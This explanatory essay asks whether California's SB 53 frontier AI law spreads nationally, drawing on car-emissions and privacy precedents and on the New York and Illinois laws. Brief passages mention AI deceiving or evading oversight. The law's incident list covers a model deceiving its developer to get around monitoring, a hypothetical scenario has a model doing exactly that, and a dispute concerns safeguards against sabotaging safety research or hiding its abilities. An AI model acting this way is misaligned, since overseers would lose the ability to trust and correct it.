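# Does the "Sacramento effect" turn California's AI safety law into national policy?

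## The claim, and what California's law requires

The Sacramento effect, named after California's capital, is the supposed tendency of the state's technology rules to become the rules of the whole United States. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The act has been in force since January 2026. It is a test case for the Sacramento effect in AI because it is formally one state's law but may set policy for the whole country in practice.

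A good deal of lobbying depends on the answer. If the effect is strong, campaigners for AI safety rules can win a national rule by persuading one legislature, and companies that dislike the rule may have to go to Congress to get rid of it. If the effect is weak, a California law may change little elsewhere. The essay *A California Effect for Artificial Intelligence* encourages supporters of AI regulation to give the state more attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, counted California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier AI developers, but the federal government had so far "largely declined to act."

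A California rule can spread beyond the state in two ways. Companies may choose to follow it everywhere because keeping a separate version of a product or procedure for California costs more than it saves. Lawyers call this de facto spread. Other legislatures may also enact the same rule, which is called de jure spread. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share SB 53's scope and definitions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

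The difference matters most when a company no longer wants to follow the rule. A developer that follows California's rule in Ohio for convenience can stop at any time, and Ohio officials have no grounds to object. A state that copies the rule into its own law can enforce it, but its legislature has to pass the rule first and can rewrite it.

### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist David Vogel introduced the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, as Vogel and Kagan (2002) recount in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. He was responding to a common fear that free trade would lead governments to compete for business by loosening their rules. Scholars already called this the Delaware effect, after the state whose management-friendly charter rules attracted corporations from the rest of the country. Vogel described the reverse, in which trade leads governments to tighten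 their rules. A company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market must meet that market's standards. Once it has paid to do so, it saves money by making everything to those standards, and it benefits if its home government imposes them on rivals that have not yet adapted.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford applied this logic to the European Union and tried to specify when it works. She also separated the two routes more sharply than earlier writers. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she argued that companies usually adopt the strict rule first, which makes other governments more likely to copy it, since firms that already comply have a reason to lobby for the same law at home. Often other governments never copy the rule, and companies follow it anyway.

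"Sacramento effect" is a later term that was first used as a complaint. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, a commentary in the libertarian magazine Reason, contains one early use, possibly the first. Published while an AI bill was pending in California, it defined the effect as the state's strict rules setting "de facto federal policy." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a hearing that American developers risked being squeezed between Brussels and "the so-called Sacramento Effect of excessive state and local mandates," according to *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, an article on the institute's site. Both were referring to the effect on company practice. The broader sense, which also covers states copying California's law, fits SB 53 better because other states have legislated.

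### What SB 53 requires

The act uses two thresholds, computing power and revenue, to determine whom it covers. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that only a handful of companies are in this group. Some critics worry that firms will deliberately stay just under one of the thresholds. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend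 each year whether to change the definitions.

The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The act doesn't cover most of what people complain about in AI, such as biased hiring software.

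The act's central requirement is that each large developer write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the precautions it applies, its use of outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The developer decides what to say on each topic, including where to set its thresholds, but breaking those thresholds once they are published violates state law. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act's text does not forbid changes that loosen the framework.

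A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may include all this in the "system card" that many companies already issue with a model, and they may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

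Incidents have deadlines. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The list of reportable incidents is short:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
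- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list leaves out the theft of model weights when nobody is hurt, which is surprising because a stolen model might do a lot of damage later.

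The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

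The maximum civil penalty for breaching the publication, reporting and framework duties is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones also owe transparency and incident reports. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the bill history at CalMatters, *SB 53* (2025), but the enacted version has no audit requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance," and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

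### Should companies follow it everywhere?

Bradford's theory has five conditions, and a frontier model under SB 53 meets them unevenly.

The first condition is a large market, because a regulator's influence depends on what a seller would lose by leaving. Bradford's counterexample is a European rule on scrapped cars, which hardly affected American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in Europe. An AI developer that left California would give up customers in the country's most populous state. Commentators also often cite the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, which reports that California hosts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This gives the state a different kind of leverage, which depends on where companies keep their offices and staff, and those can move more easily than customers can.

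The regulator also needs the capacity to enforce its rules. For Bradford, this includes the power to penalize non-compliant firms severely by shutting them out of the market, which SB 53 does not give the Attorney General. The maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Fines for several violations would add up, and bad publicity would also hurt a developer, but SB 53 still meets this condition poorly.

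Strict rules are the third condition, since a company that satisfies the strictest regulator usually satisfies the rest. SB 53 had no federal rival when it passed, but it may not be strict in substance, since the legislature's own findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though inconsistently. Low compliance costs make national adherence more likely, and Vogel and Kagan list a low cost of change, relative to the value of the market, among the conditions for a California effect. But low costs also make the effect harder to prove. If a developer publishes a framework that covers its users in all 50 states, California may have caused that, or the developer may have been going to do it anyway.

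The fourth condition is that the target of regulation cannot easily leave. Bradford thinks product rules spread to other jurisdictions more easily than financial ones because consumers stay where they live, whereas capital can move to places with lighter rules. Frontier models share features of both, since their users stay where they are but developers have some choice about where to train them and where to put their headquarters. How far SB 53 reaches a developer that relocates is a separate legal question.

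The last condition is that the product must be costly or impractical to split by region. Bradford, interviewed in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), said this condition is the most important to the analysis. AI seems likely to meet it. Josephson (2024) points out that training data enters so early in a model's creation that keeping separate models for separate places would be very expensive. But Josephson was discussing a hypothetical rule about Californians' personal data, and the argument is weaker for safety features that a developer adds late. For example, a developer could filter a chatbot's answers for users in Fresno but not in Phoenix.

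SB 53, though, regulates mostly documents and procedures, which divide instead into public and confidential parts. The public part spreads almost automatically, because people in Ohio can read a framework on a public website as easily as people in California can, and the model it describes usually has only one version. The confidential part does not spread this way. Incident reports go to one office in California and are exempt from the state's public records law, and a developer gains no economy of scale by sending copies to Texas.

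Another difficulty is that most of the research Vogel and Kagan review finds that the California effect works for rules about products and much less for rules about how companies make them. Fritz Scharpf, one of the scholars they cite, observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so a foreign buyer's standards give the steelmaker no reason to clean up. SB 53 is largely a rule about process. Bradford believes the effect reaches further than this research suggests. She may be right about AI, because a developer that trains a single model for every market has only one process to regulate, whereas a steel company can run a clean mill in one country and a dirty one in another.

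These are reasons to expect California's rules to spread, which is weaker evidence than seeing them spread. In *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, Frankenreiter warns that many scholars assume California effects exist although evidence for them is scarce. The two most cited precedents, car emissions and consumer privacy, need checking before anyone relies on them.

### A standard, a blueprint or an overreach

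Brookings holds that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard" because most major AI companies operate in California. Governor Newsom focused instead on other states copying the law. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for them and argued that California should shape AI policy beyond its borders, especially without a comprehensive federal framework, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports in *California's SB 53*. On another occasion, he conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough," as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

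The R Street Institute accepts much of the Brookings description but dislikes the effect it describes. In *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, it objected to the almost 50 AI bills then pending in California and called on Congress to step in. Thierer made the democratic case in testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. States are supposed to be laboratories that try out policies on themselves, but Thierer argued that this ideal fails when one or two big states impose their approach on everyone and companies across the country must meet the most aggressive rule. The objection has merit, since voters in Ohio did not elect the California legislature. But it assumes that the Sacramento effect is real, and it is stronger against a law that dictates how models must behave than against one that mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

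Four tests can settle whether the claim is true of SB 53 or any other California rule. The first is whether companies apply the rule outside California, and whether they would have behaved that way without it. The second is whether other states copy it, and how much of the original remains in their versions. The third is whether anyone can enforce it, which requires both a way to detect violations and a penalty large enough to matter. The fourth is whether it survives federal opposition. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts, or displaces, it.

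## Two precedents: car emissions and consumer privacy

Car emissions are the usual example given to show that California can regulate the whole country. California's rules did reach much of the country, but largely because other states copied them, which they could do only because Congress let them. The popular account credits carmakers instead. & the West (2019), a Stanford publication, called California's rules the "de-facto nationwide standard" on the grounds that carmakers do not design for different standards, and that California and about a dozen states that follow it make up roughly a third of the car market. But carmakers did design for different standards, for years at a time.

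### Permission from Congress

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. Carmakers wanted a single national standard, and several states were preparing to follow California's lead. California's delegation won an exception for the state, partly because it had a smog problem and had begun regulating vehicle emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

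Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which contains both the ban and the exception, does not name California. It exempts any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had. The state must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for each new set of standards. After a hearing and public comments, the EPA has to grant the waiver unless it finds one of three faults:

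- California was arbitrary in judging that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones;
- California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements on feasibility and lead time.

The EPA has rarely refused California a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100 requests since 1967 and one refusal, in 2008, which the agency reversed a year later.

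Congress extended part of this privilege to other states in 1977, when many of them were missing federal air-quality deadlines. Section 177 lets a state with an approved type of air-quality plan adopt California's standards without asking the EPA, but the state must copy them exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred these states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle," different from both the California and federal versions. The reasoning was that carmakers had to build California cars anyway, so selling them in New York as well would not burden them much.

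A federal court has enforced the requirement that other states' car emissions standards be identical to California's. California originally required electric cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in 1998, then repealed the requirement for 1998 through 2002 when the batteries weren't ready. New York kept the original quota. Carmakers sued, and in 1998 a federal appeals court held that New York could not enforce a rule that California had dropped.

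Other states have greatly enlarged California's market power by adopting its vehicle standards. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) puts California's own share of new light-vehicle sales at 11.0%. By April 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of its standards. Together with California, they made up 39.7% of new light-vehicle registrations and 25.4% of new heavy-vehicle registrations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dow's *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (2026) gives a slightly lower count of 16 states. Fewer states have adopted the most demanding rule, which requires a rising share of electric cars. California and the 11 states that have adopted that rule account for 29% of new-vehicle sales, according to industry data in ARY News' *US automakers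 caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*.

### California cars and 49-state cars

The early history of emissions controls has one clear example of companies spreading a California practice nationwide. Carmakers voluntarily fitted a valve that controls leaking engine gases to all new cars sold in California in 1961, and to cars throughout the country in 1963. The costlier exhaust standards that followed did not spread this way. In 1975 California allowed 0.9 grams of unburned hydrocarbons and 9 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, while the federal limits were 1.5 and 15, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). Manufacturers sold one version of a car in California and a "49-state" version everywhere else. The paper's own analysis covers only the 49-state version because Chen and colleagues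 lacked data on the other.

Congress had expected this. A Senate report on the 1967 act said that an industry facing "only one potential variation" could keep its costs down. California's limits were not always stricter than the federal ones. From 1981 to 1993, California allowed 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, while the federal limit was 3.4. This was legal because California's standards are judged as a package.

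It made economic sense for carmakers to build a separate version for California. Chen and colleagues put the cost of emission controls on a 1981 car at roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. Only part of that would have been due to California's extra demands, but a carmaker that built its whole fleet to California's limits would have paid that part on many cars that didn't need it for each one that did. Designing, testing and distributing a second version also cost money, but evidently less.

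This changed when other states began to copy California. In 1990 California adopted its low-emission vehicle program, and in October 1991 thirteen northeastern members of a regional air-pollution commission pledged to adopt it too. Massachusetts, New York and Maine soon did. In the fall of 1993 carmakers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in all 49 other states if the northeastern states gave up California's program, especially its electric-car quota.

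Negotiations took more than four years. Under the final deal, the cleaner cars arrived in the Northeast in 1999 and in the rest of the country in 2001. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the quota and the standards for heavier vehicles. In its Federal Register rule (1998), the EPA promoted the benefit to carmakers, who could now "design and test vehicles to one set of standards nationwide." The National Research Council concluded that the deal could not have happened without both California's program and the other states' right to adopt it. It also credited California's program with making the next federal standards, for 2004 models, stricter than they would otherwise have been.

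In Bradford's usual sequence, companies adopt a strict rule and then lobby other governments to copy it. With low-emission cars, states first copied the rule or threatened to, and carmakers then offered to sell cleaner cars nationwide to stop them. It is also clearer than usual what the companies would have done otherwise, because they had spent years selling dirtier cars in the other 49 states and made their offer only after the northeastern states acted. Even so, the national program was a negotiated version of California's that left out its most ambitious part.

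Regulators have strong tools for enforcing car emissions rules. A carmaker must certify a model before selling it, so a regulator can keep an offending car off the market. SB 53 gives regulators no such power. Penalties can also grow with sales. Under the federal standards of the 1970s, a carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, or up to $1 billion for 100,000 cars.

### Congress revokes the waivers

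California's car emissions standards depend on federal permission, which makes them vulnerable to changes in federal policy. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew California's waiver for greenhouse-gas and electric-car standards. Fourteen other states and the District of Columbia, which had adopted the greenhouse-gas standards, also lost the authority to enforce them. The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022.

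In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which allows a simple majority to cancel recent agency rules. The resolutions canceled waivers for a package of rules on cleaner trucks, for limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines, and for the car rule that would have raised the electric share of new sales from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

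California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision about one state's request and not a "rule," so the Congressional Review Act does not cover it. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had reached the same view before the vote. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports that the judge, Haywood Gilliam, saw "some irregularity" in what Congress did but suggested that California's argument was legally untested. Much of the case since then has concerned who may take part in it. The docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* listed no ruling on the merits as of late October 2026.

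Exactly a year after the signing, the EPA announced that it was sending Congress four more waivers for the same treatment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). These include the waiver for California's previous generation of clean-car rules, according to DieselNet's *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers* (2026), so losing them would take away much of what the state could fall back on. Shepardson's *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (2026) reported that if the administration succeeded, it would indefinitely bar California from regulating tailpipe emissions. On September 2, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington issued a preliminary injunction against the plan. The EPA said it was considering an immediate appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

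For now, California cannot enforce the three canceled sets of standards, and its older ones depend on a temporary order. Carmakers dislike the uncertainty. After California issued emergency regulations to fill the gap, their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), complained that the only secure way to certify a car was still under the rules Congress had blocked. It asked the state to promise not to punish companies that followed the emergency or federal rules instead.

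### Privacy rights for Californians only

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), signed in June 2018 and in force since January 2020, needed no federal waiver. It gives Californians the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. The original act applied to any business that handled the data of 50,000 Californians, wherever it was located. The National Taxpayers Union's *California Attempting to Make National Law*, a hostile commentary, calculates that 50,000 is 0.18% of the state's adults and cites an estimate that the act covered some 500,000 American businesses. But the CCPA did not require a company in Ohio to give its Ohio customers the same rights as its Californian ones.

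Some companies voluntarily extended the act's rights beyond California. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would give the core rights to all its customers in the United States. This is the best-known example of the Sacramento effect in privacy, but it is weak evidence that California caused the change, because Microsoft had already promised in 2018 to give customers worldwide the main rights in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which overlap heavily with California's. Facebook took the opposite approach in July 2020, when it introduced a setting called Limited Data Use that restricted what it did with data from other businesses about people in California. Treating one state differently is easier for a website than for a carmaker, because the website only needs a good guess at the user's location, while the carmaker needs a second design and a second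 round of tests.

Frankenreiter used the GDPR to test for the effect systematically, examining how American online services changed their privacy policies and, for a hand-coded sample, how much protection the new versions gave. If separate treatment were expensive, services with users on both continents should have given Americans the European protections. That effect was largely missing, and services often limited the stronger terms to Europeans. This is better evidence than one company's announcement, but it bears on the CCPA only indirectly, since a company may find it easier to separate Europeans from Americans than Californians from Nevadans.

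The CCPA is also easier to police than SB 53. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the first public enforcement action under the CCPA. The state accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and ignoring opt-out signals from their browsers. An investigator can test whether a website ignores those signals by visiting it, but can't check that way whether an AI developer follows its safety framework when it uses its own models internally.

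### Virginia's version wins

Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran found in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2019) that over half the states had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces within about a year of the CCPA's passage. They argued that California did more than Europe to prompt this activity. But no other state enacted a comprehensive privacy law until Virginia did in March 2021.

Virginia's privacy law is weaker than California's in several ways. It counts an exchange of data as a sale only if the buyer pays money, whereas California's covers any valuable consideration, such as free advertising services. Virginia's law leaves out employees' data. It gives companies 30 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, with no expiry date on that rule, while California ended its automatic grace period in 2023. It never lets individuals sue, though California does after some data breaches.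 Virginia is stricter on one point, requiring companies to get consent before they process sensitive data such as health information. Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill.

By the end of 2025, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws on the usual count, which excludes Florida's because it covers so few companies. Most of the 17 that came after Virginia's follow its structure and vocabulary, though Utah's and Iowa's are weaker and Maryland's is stricter, banning the sale of sensitive data altogether. Some also include parts of California's law, such as its broader definition of a sale, which Colorado and Connecticut adopted. But the number of state privacy laws greatly overstates how far California's own rules have spread.

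### The federal bills of 2022 and 2024

Businesses that disliked the growing number of state laws asked Congress for a single federal law. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank critical of the CCPA, predicted in *Why Can't Congress Pass Federal Data Privacy Legislation* (December 2019) that the act's real legacy might be to doom a bipartisan federal law. The prediction has held up fairly well, although California was not the only obstacle.

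The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to becoming a national privacy law. In July 2022 a House committee approved it 53 to 2, with both opposing votes from California Democrats. The bill would have displaced most state privacy laws. Its sponsors tried to win California over by preserving its residents' right to sue over data breaches and by letting the state's privacy agency enforce the federal law. The agency still objected that the bill would prevent California from ever going further. Governor Newsom opposed it too, and in September House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said that it did not guarantee the protections California already had. The full House never voted on it.

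A second attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, appeared in April 2024 and would also have overridden most state privacy laws. California's officials opposed it for the same reason, but this time other disputes probably mattered more. House Republican leaders disliked the bill, and civil rights groups abandoned it after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. The committee canceled its vote in June.

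California's representatives helped stop a weaker federal rule but lacked the influence to pass a stronger one, so the state kept its law without getting a national version of it.

### What the precedents predict for AI

SB 53 has no equivalent of sections 209 and 177 of the Clean Air Act. That makes it safer in one respect, because Congress has no waiver to cancel by a simple majority. To block it, opponents need a new federal statute or a court ruling. But California also has no federal law authorizing it to regulate first, as it does for cars.

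Other states can adopt SB 53 without anyone's approval, and they can rewrite it as they please. Carmakers never had to build more than two versions of a car, whereas AI developers could face a different rule in every state that legislates. If the 1990s are a guide, this would make developers more eager for a national standard and more willing to offer something in return. They would also try to keep the most burdensome provisions out of it, as carmakers did with the electric-car quota. Until a national standard exists, the 49-state car suggests that developers will comply with a costly duty only in the states that impose it, whenever they can separate that duty from the rest of their business.

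Privacy is the closer parallel because California's privacy law, like SB 53, rests on a state's ordinary powers. If AI follows the same pattern, SB 53 will prompt other states to legislate but won't determine what they enact. The second or third state's law may become a more popular template than California's, particularly if the regulated companies prefer it. California's members of Congress will also resist any federal AI law that caps state requirements below California's.

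## How SB 53's model reached New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, and the New York bill was stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of it with California's text. New York governors often make such deals through "chapter amendments," which the legislature passes after the governor signs the original bill. The RAISE amendments became law in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds outside audits.

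### What New York gave up

The most important provision New York dropped was a ban on releasing dangerous models. The June bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. SB 53 has no such ban. New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The June bill also required broader incident reporting, as Phillips-Robins and Singer explain in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026). The bill covered companies that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, whereas the final act uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

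The amendments made the bill more demanding in a few places. Under the June version, a harm counted only if, among other things, it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities. The final act drops that test. It also adds California's transparency reports and requires a more detailed safety framework than the original "safety and security protocol."

Several differences from California's law remain:

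- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery.
- Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York until they file a statement of their ownership and contacts. They must also help pay for the program, and breaking these rules can cost $1,000 a day.
- The Department of Financial Services can consider new reporting and publication rules and issue them itself. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.
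- The act has no whistleblower protections, probably because New York's existing laws may already cover these employees.
- It applies only to models that someone develops or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing research.

The rulemaking power may matter most in the long run because it lets New York move away from California's model without another legislative vote.

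New York's RAISE Act probably does not require outside audits, although summaries of it differ on this point. FPF's comparison lists no audit requirement, but it described the amendments before the legislature adopted them. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) attributes independent verification only to Illinois. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so he has reason to know what New York law requires of the company.

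### Illinois adds audits

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. It keeps the core of California's model, and its main addition is a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. California's legislature had dropped a similar requirement, with a later start date, from SB 53.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
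|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Probably not | From 2028 |

Audits would help show whether developers follow their frameworks, including in their internal use of unreleased models, which outsiders never see. But the developer writes the framework, so a company with a weak one could pass its audit.

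Lawmakers in other states have considered similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Phillips-Robins and Singer add Utah. Michigan's bill is not a copy of SB 53, since it was already pending in July 2025, when the Carnegie Endowment compared it with the California and New York bills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, names only New York and Illinois as places where the law had inspired similar frameworks.

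### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company to evade monitoring. The model was in ordinary internal use, and its behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under SB 53, and New York and Illinois share California's definitions.

The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California by March 16. New York's reporting period could also start before California's, because a company may reasonably believe, several days before it has confirmation, that an incident has happened. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both California and New York would require a report within 24 hours.

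The developer could legally wait 12 more days to report to California, but it would gain little, because most of the work is finding out what happened, and it has to do that by Thursday anyway. California's officials would therefore probably receive the report on New York's schedule. Officials in Ohio would still receive no report, although people there might benefit if the shorter deadline made the company investigate faster.

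Audits will probably spread the same way. A developer usually has one framework for its whole business, so an auditor working to satisfy Illinois would check the same practices that protect people in other states. If developers follow the strictest rule on each point, national practice from 2028 will combine California's framework, the deadline in New York and Illinois, and Illinois's audits. California would then no longer set the standard, although it supplied the original model.

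### Did California cause the convergence?

The evidence that New York copied California is unusually direct. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the RAISE Act often reproduces SB 53's wording, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and most of its legislative findings. But New York's legislature had voted to regulate frontier AI before SB 53 became law. SB 53 changed the content of New York's law, but there is little reason to think it prompted the state to regulate.

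An earlier California bill may have influenced both. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on the most capable models. The Carnegie Endowment says the controversy over that bill is partly why later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

Industry lobbying is another possible cause. Hochul never publicly explained the change, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke companies. They also report that many observers regarded the switch as a concession to the tech industry. While she was still deciding, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), which compares the two measures. Lobbying and California's example probably worked together. Pressure from companies can explain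 why Hochul weakened the bill, and SB 53 gave her a substitute that could satisfy the industry while still letting her sign an AI safety law.

SB 53 led New York to weaken its rules, at least on fines and dangerous releases, whereas Vogel's theory holds that a large, strict market leads other governments to raise their standards to its level. Illinois then moved toward stricter rules.

The European Union is a weaker explanation for the wording of the state laws. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that New York took from California. The EU is a stronger rival explanation for what companies do. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already asked developers of the most capable models to write safety frameworks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

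All three had also published frameworks before either the Code or SB 53 existed: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it had published its own framework in February 2025. California therefore didn't bring these frameworks into existence, but it did make them binding. A company that broke its public safety promises used to risk some bad press, and since January 2026 it has also risked a penalty. SB 53 also makes companies publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with its promises, whereas the Code mostly has companies give theirs to European regulators.

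### Matching laws or stronger ones

OpenAI calls the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism." Lehane argues that Congress should eventually set a national standard, but that until it does, states can create one in practice by passing laws that mirror one another. He wants states to agree on safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warns that adding more would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork that diverts developers' resources from safety. He also thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

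Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and has since supported successively stronger state bills, treating each law as a minimum for the next state to improve on. It accepts some differences between states to get stricter rules, while OpenAI accepts a less ambitious rule to keep state laws uniform.

So far the two strategies have produced similar results. Lehane's list includes audits, which California does not require, so OpenAI's idea of a matching law already includes Illinois's improvement. A state that went well beyond Illinois, perhaps by reviving New York's ban on dangerous releases, would show how much the companies disagree. In privacy law, Virginia's milder statute became the usual template, which suggests that the version companies prefer has an advantage. In frontier AI, however, the latest state to legislate has adopted the strictest audit rule.

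### The first alleged breach

SB 53's central duty is that developers follow their own frameworks, and a dispute over it began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for such models, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

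OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only proxies it considered reasonable. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and thought the requirement was clear.

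This dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove detail. But the law also let the Midas Project accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, so OpenAI had to defend its reading of the framework as a matter of legal compliance. Any safeguards that California forced OpenAI to add would probably have protected users in every state, since the company was releasing one model to all of them.

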